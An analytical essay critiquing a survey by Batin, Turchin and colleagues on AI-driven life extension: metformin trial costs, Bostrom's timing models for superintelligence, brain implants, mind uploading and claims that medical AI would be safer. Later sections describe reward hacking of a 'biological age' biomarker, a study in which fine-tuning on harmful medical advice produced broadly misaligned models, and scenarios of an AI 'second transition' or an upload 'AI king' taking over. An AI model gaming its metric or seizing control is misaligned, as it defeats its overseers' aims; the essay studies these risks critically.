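The most damaging criticism concerned the cost of the pills. At two cents a day, 80 years of metformin for five billion people would cost about $3 trillion, or $12,000 for each of the 250 million lives saved. Turchin and colleagues put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $1,500. Turchin answered that buying bulk powder could cut the cost of a lifetime's supply to about $50, or $1,000 per life saved. The commenter objected that someone would still have to turn the powder into pills and deliver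 them, but accepted that the trial might be a good use of charitable money if other people then bought the drug. Turchin conceded that the model gave only an order-of-magnitude estimate and promised a fuller one that would include the chance of success and the share of people who would take the drug.

Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine leads the trial, called Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME). MedPath describes a plan to follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years at a cost of $45–70 million. The trial is designed to test whether metformin delays age-related diseases, so even a success wouldn't prove that taking it from early life adds a year of life.

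By 2019, according to the Lifespan.io article *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*, Barzilai had persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration to accept the trial's design and had raised much of the money, but he was still looking for the rest. The trial was still only partially funded around the middle of 2024, according to Fight Aging!'s *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded*. Metformin is generic, so no company stands to profit from paying for the trial. Scientists have also become less sure of the drug, and in the Lifespan.io interview *Nir Barzilai* he defends it against a review that questioned whether it slows aging at all.

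### Speed against safety

If advanced AI would end aging, each day of delay means deaths it could have prevented. Batin and colleagues write that Nick Bostrom "shows" the toll to be 100,000 lives a day, but the essay they cite, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), doesn't contain that figure. Bostrom estimated instead that every second of delay in colonizing the local supercluster of galaxies forfeits at least ten trillion potential lives, those of people who don't exist yet. The figure of 100,000 is plausible, since about 170,000 people die every day from all causes.

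He concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a small improvement in the odds of having that future outweighs a long wait. He calculated that reducing existential risk, the risk of wiping out humanity or permanently ruining its prospects, by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

Batin and colleagues could have found some support in the last section of Bostrom's essay, where he considers a "person-affecting" view. On this view, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who holds it has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone, and so has more reason to hurry.

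He worked out that balance 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), assuming that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97%.

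This result depends on a very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the formula would give a break-even risk of 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, although in practice the alternative is to launch later. When Bostrom allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer, the best choice in his models is often a delay, typically of a few years at most. He favors reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system.

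In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and he doesn't accept Bostrom's promise to deal with them in later work as an excuse. He also thinks the models are wrong about what living people want. He writes that an average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying for a chance to live to 1,000. His main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

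Bostrom partly anticipates the point about preferences. Some of his models assume people are cautious about gambling the years they already have, which lengthens the recommended delays. He also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. But he has no answer on consent, and a longer expected life wouldn't entitle a company to take the gamble for everyone. On future generations, his own 2003 essay is the best reason not to use the 97% figure to guide policy.

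Bostrom makes a side remark relevant to Batin and Turchin's program, that effective anti-aging treatments could move the best launch date for superintelligence back considerably if they arrived without it. Suppose people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait for superintelligence would then involve about as many deaths as a 9.5-year wait does now, since people would face today's risk for five years and a tenth of it for the other 45. Most people alive today could still expect to see the launch, and researchers would have had 50 years to make it safe.

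He doesn't expect such a breakthrough soon, because new medicines need long trials. The effect is also smaller in some of his models. When he assumes that death rates fall sharply just as AGI becomes possible, and discounts future years at 3%, the best pause gets only moderately longer. At a 1.5% discount rate it gets much longer, especially if the AI is still very dangerous.

This is a better argument for life extension than the one about doubling rates, because it holds even for people who fear AI. Turchin and colleagues came close to it in 2018. In section 8 of their draft, they call preventing aging and preventing human extinction the same task at two levels, and suggest that people who expect to live longer will care more about global risks. They consider whether research on aging could help someone make a dangerous virus, and conclude that simple drugs carry no such risk. They also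 worry that AI safety researchers will grow old before they solve the problem, and note that Bostrom would turn 45 that year. However, they never suggest that slower aging would let everyone else wait for those researchers to finish.

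## Merging with AI, and whether medical AI would be safer

Batin and colleagues devote less than three of their survey's 17 pages to AGI and superintelligence. They call superintelligence "by definition unpredictable" and rely on futurists such as Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge for ideas about what it might do. These pages contain very little experimental evidence, but the paper's claim that medical AI would be safer depends on them.

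### The robot physician

Batin, Turchin and colleagues expect that once AGI is cheap, everyone will have an AI assistant that is both personal doctor and medical researcher. It would track a person's aging biomarkers through wearable devices, adjust the treatment every day, order the drugs and remind the patient to take them. Home robots would supervise exercise and keep old people company, and drones would deliver defibrillators in emergencies. The paper cites no test of such an assistant.

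A medical AI that adjusted treatment daily would need biomarkers that respond correctly to treatment, which researchers don't yet have for people. Daily adjustments would also make it hard to tell what worked, since a patient who changes drugs on Monday and feels better on Friday might have recovered anyway. Batin and colleagues hope home robots will make clinical trials cheaper by recording what patients do and take. Those records would help, but a trial also needs a comparison group, so the robots would have to assign treatments at random and keep them unchanged long enough to see a difference.

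AGI would also provide "artificial scientists" that form hypotheses, run experiments in robotic laboratories and write papers. Elsewhere, "Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension" cites Adam, a robot that investigated yeast genes, as an example of exaggerated publicity. It states that no publications followed Adam's announcement in 2009, but its reference for Adam is a 2010 paper.

In late 2026, AI systems prove theorems that had been open for decades and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Mathematics suits them because a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas an AI studying aging would still have to wait years to see how long its mice live.

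### Replacing the body

The authors next propose a "humoral interface", a link through which a computer could read what the immune system has detected and give it new instructions. Kurzweil expected this in the 2020s. Tiny robots or altered cells in the blood would then take over more and more of the body's work:

1. They watch for new diseases.
2. They help treat them by killing bacteria, viruses and cancer cells and repairing blood vessels.
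3. They repair the body continuously, including the damage from aging.
4. They replace the body's cells, leaving an artificial body that doesn't age. The authors think this will probably require superhuman AI.

Medicine has begun the second step. On 30 August 2017, the day before *Informatica* received the manuscript, US regulators approved a leukemia treatment that genetically alters patients' own immune cells to attack the cancer. Turchin now leans toward a similar approach, suggesting in 2023 that AI-controlled "bionanorobots" might be modified human stem cells or immune cells.

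The last step draws on K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) and Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine* (2003), which describe machines that nobody has built. Batin and colleagues imagine injecting a single self-replicating robot whose copies replace the body's cells within hours or weeks, except perhaps the neurons that hold personal experience. A body has roughly 37 trillion cells, so the number of robots would have to double about 45 times (2^45 is 35 trillion). That means doubling every seven and a half hours to finish in two weeks, or every 20 minutes to finish in 15 hours, which is about as fast as the bacterium *E. coli* doubles in ideal conditions.

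Biology therefore doesn't rule out the speed, but stopping the replication would be a problem. With enough raw material, one extra week at the slower rate would multiply the robots by about six million. Turchin and Denkenberger, who both worked on the survey, later noted with Green in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019) that molecular manufacturing without self-replication is regarded as safer than nanorobots.

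### The Upgrade Net

Batin and colleagues introduce their plan for merging with AI by quoting what they call a tweet by Elon Musk: "Humans must merge with machines or become irrelevant in AI age". The quotation is the headline of the CNBC article they cite. They expected Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, to start by treating depression and other mental illnesses. They thought its implants might then control emotions to prevent suicide and road rage, and eventually enhance healthy people.

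Batin, Turchin and colleagues propose their own route, the Upgrade Net, which begins with the patient organizations they urge readers to join. "Biohackers" would take bigger risks by experimenting on themselves. Implants would later connect members' brains directly in a "neuroweb". Since direct contact between brains could be confusing, an AI "firewall" would control what each person shared. An AI "dispatcher" would keep track of conversations and supply links and illustrations. An AGI assistant would then act as an extra layer of each member's brain.

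Finally, people and computers would merge into one system, with members keeping as much independence as they liked. Backups of their brain data would make them practically immortal unless a global catastrophe destroyed everything. A collective brain is very far from a patients' forum, and the reference for the neuroweb is a slide presentation subtitled "Results of Foresight & Call for Action".

### Brain implants in 2026

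Neuralink started with paralysis instead of depression. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralyzed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the operation on 28 January 2024, in which a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine electrode threads into the part of Arbaugh's brain that controls movement. The implant lets him move a computer cursor by thinking.

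Neuralink had more than 30 participants by November 2026, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). One of them, Bradford Smith, has the paralyzing disease ALS and types with his brain signals. *420亿估值背后* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes a July company video in which a participant drives a powered wheelchair, as well as a study of robotic arms. In another trial, Neuralink turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice the patient had before falling ill. Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data have not yet been published.

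On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial of its brain implant, which is still experimental. A pivotal trial can support an application for approval. LINK will enroll people with ALS, according to Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. Silverman reports that the company didn't say how many people would take part or for how long.

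China has moved faster. Its regulator approved an implant called NEO for clinical use in March 2026 (Chu, *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, 2026). Tsinghua University and the company Neuracle developed it to help paralyzed people regain hand movement and control devices (Business Today, *China beats Elon Musk's Neuralink to market*, 2026). In July, a patient in Shanghai became the first person in the world to receive a commercially approved implant of this type, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026).

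These devices are valuable to people who can't move or speak, but they are a long way from an Upgrade Net. They mostly read signals from the brain, whereas a neuroweb would also have to send thoughts into it. Some implants do stimulate the brain. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose implant stimulates his brain to support his recovery and also lets him control a computer. But this kind of stimulation is much simpler than transmitting an idea or a memory.

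Arbaugh's implant had 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 84 million neurons in a human brain. It let him move a cursor, so Vance overstates it when he writes of AI "fused right into his brain". Companies still have to collect long-term safety data on patients with severe disabilities, and healthy people would need much stronger evidence before agreeing to brain surgery.

### Copying minds and rebuilding the dead

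Batin and colleagues expect people to upload their minds into computers once superintelligence exists. Their survey describes a project that is good evidence of how hard this is, a simulation of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but three decades later the simulation still didn't fully reproduce its behavior.

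Batin, Turchin and colleagues consider two views of consciousness. If it is purely information, an ordinary computer could hold a mind. If it requires something more, such as a quantum process or an unbroken chain of causes, they think a special computer could provide it. They conclude that transfer is possible "in either case", but this doesn't follow, because if being the same person requires an unbroken chain of causes, a mind rebuilt from records centuries after death would be a new person with the old one's memories.

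Batin, Turchin and colleagues hope to find out which parts of the brain produce subjective experience by replacing a brain gradually, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. But if each replacement part did its job perfectly, the person would report feeling the same whether or not their experience had changed, so the experiment couldn't detect a loss of consciousness.

The paper's most extravagant idea is that a superintelligence could simulate the past in enough detail to reconstruct everyone who ever lived. Most of those people left no record, so many different pasts would fit the surviving evidence, and a simulation couldn't show which medieval peasants had really existed.

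Some of the citations also point to the wrong sources. The one for the number of frozen bodies leads to a skin sensor, the one for resurrecting the dead to a ring for calling emergency help, and the one for simulating the past to a company that checks whether patients take their pills. Batin and colleagues' manuscript has the same wrong reference numbers, so the journal's typesetters didn't introduce them.

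The worm simulation, the leukemia treatment and the brain implants, which the survey doesn't mention, are all real. But they support only the first steps, and give no reason to expect nanotechnological bodies or uploaded minds.

### The argument that medical AI would be safer

In their introduction, Batin and colleagues promise to "demonstrate" that medical AI will develop into a beneficial superintelligence. When they reach the subject, they say that AI safety is beyond the scope of their work and offer a few short arguments, which rest on five premises:

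- AI keeps the values of the people who create it.
- Medical AI aims to preserve human life, while military AI generally aims to destroy it.
- Brain implants would make human minds part of the AI system, so their values would guide it.
- AI based on uploaded minds would be less likely to improve itself rapidly and without limit, because a brain's structure is complex and hard to understand.
- The orthogonality thesis may have exceptions, so an AI's intelligence and goals may not be completely independent.

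Denkenberger later clarified the claim, which is that AGI growing out of narrow medical AI would probably be safer than AGI coming from a military, another government agency, a private company or an open project.

"Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension" also gives two reasons why medical AI might be more dangerous. Research on implants and uploads could lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular person. Bostrom considers this dangerous because its builders might reproduce the brain's abilities without its human values. Medical AI might also be under less control than military AI and begin improving itself unchecked. The paper doesn't answer these objections or discuss how much weight they deserve.

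### Do good purposes produce good AI?

An AI learns from its training, which may not match its creators' intentions. Even if its designers mean well, a medical system rewarded for lowering people's "biological age" could learn to change the biomarker used to measure it without making anyone live longer.

Medical subject matter doesn't make an AI benevolent either. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues gave ordinary language models extra training on conversations in which an assistant gives subtly harmful medical advice. They trained other models on risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They then asked the models open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and used another AI to grade the answers. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they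 expressed harmful aims or attitudes. About 99% were coherent, so the training hadn't simply broken the models.

The result also gives Batin and colleagues some support. If bad medical training can make a model worse in general, good medical training might make it better. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers similarly found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior. But in both cases the effect came from the content of the training, and a military developer could use the same harmless examples.

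Preserving life is an incomplete goal, even if an AI learns it perfectly. A system whose only goal was human survival might ban mountaineering, or keep dying patients on machines against their wishes. Doctors avoid this by respecting consent, which is missing from the paper's safety argument. Medical tools can also be misused. Software that predicts toxicity to make drugs safer could also help someone find toxic compounds.

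The contrast with other developers is weak too, because most of the medical AI in the survey came from private companies, including IBM and Google, and Denkenberger lists private companies among the less safe origins. The leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google trained for many uses and then applied to medicine, among other fields. Unless that changes, AGI won't develop from medical AI, and the paper's argument won't apply to the systems people have to make safe.

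### Would human minds keep AI safe?

Putting people inside an AI system helps only if they have good values and remain in charge. In their 2019 paper, Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment problem returns if the person at the center of an AI has different values from the rest of humanity. They also adopt Bostrom's warning about a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI appears inside the system and no longer needs its human parts. The Upgrade Net seems especially vulnerable to this, because AI would control the messages between its members from the start.

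Uploaded minds could become powerful even if they found it hard to redesign themselves. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a biological brain would experience a year in less than nine hours, and its owners could make copies. Turchin and colleagues discuss an "AI king", a human upload that gains power mainly from fast hardware and could take over the world through manipulation and new weapons. If an upload can't improve its own brain structure because it is too hard to understand, other people may be unable to check it either.

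Batin and colleagues' appeal to exceptions to the orthogonality thesis favors medical AI only if learning to heal people, specifically, produces kindness. If intelligence by itself tended to produce kindness, a sufficiently intelligent military AI would become kind too, and medical AI would have no advantage. Even if the thesis has no exceptions, medical AI could still be safer, because the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and doesn't predict which ones developers will create.

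### A global police force

Batin and colleagues suggest that the Upgrade Net could act as a global police force that identifies "potential terrorist behavior" and stops anyone else from creating dangerous AI. For this to work, the network would have to be stronger than any rival and able to watch people who never joined it. The authors don't say who would give it that authority or how an outsider could appeal its decisions.

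Looking for potential terrorists would also produce huge numbers of false alarms. Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, or 8,000 in a world of 8 billion, and the network classifies 99% of people correctly. It would identify 7,920 of the attackers and flag about 80 million innocent people, roughly 10,000 for every real attacker.

Turchin and Denkenberger developed the idea in a separate paper. In a draft titled *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, they say that discussing a solution doesn't mean they advocate it. The published version, which they wrote with Brian Patrick Green, distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global ones, which protect the world from every AI. The distinction exposes a gap in the 2017 argument, because even a perfectly safe medical AI wouldn't stop a military from building a dangerous one, which was supposed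 to be the police force's job.

Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions into four groups: no advanced AI, one dominant AI, many AIs that police one another, and humans inside AI. In the third group, an "AI police" of many systems would use its combined intelligence to stop any member from growing out of control, somewhat like an immune system. They put the network of connected, self-improving people in the fourth group and cite the life-extension survey for the idea that medical AI might lead to such a network.

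Batin, Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that one AI could still kill everyone with a virus or a huge bomb before the others reacted, and that the network could collapse into war or dictatorship. They add that a country that set out to build an AI to suppress all others might provoke a nuclear attack before the AI was finished.

They are less careful about consent. They repeat another researcher's advice to avoid proposing "draconian surveillance", because it makes AI safety look like the problem. But the first approach they recommend is a collection of specialized AI services that could support "ubiquitous surveillance" and an AI police. They also recommend research on uploads or models of human minds, organizations in which people and AI work together, ready-made AI "mind-bricks" with limited abilities, and safety sold as a service. The list does not include the network of brain implants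 that was supposed to grow out of medicine.
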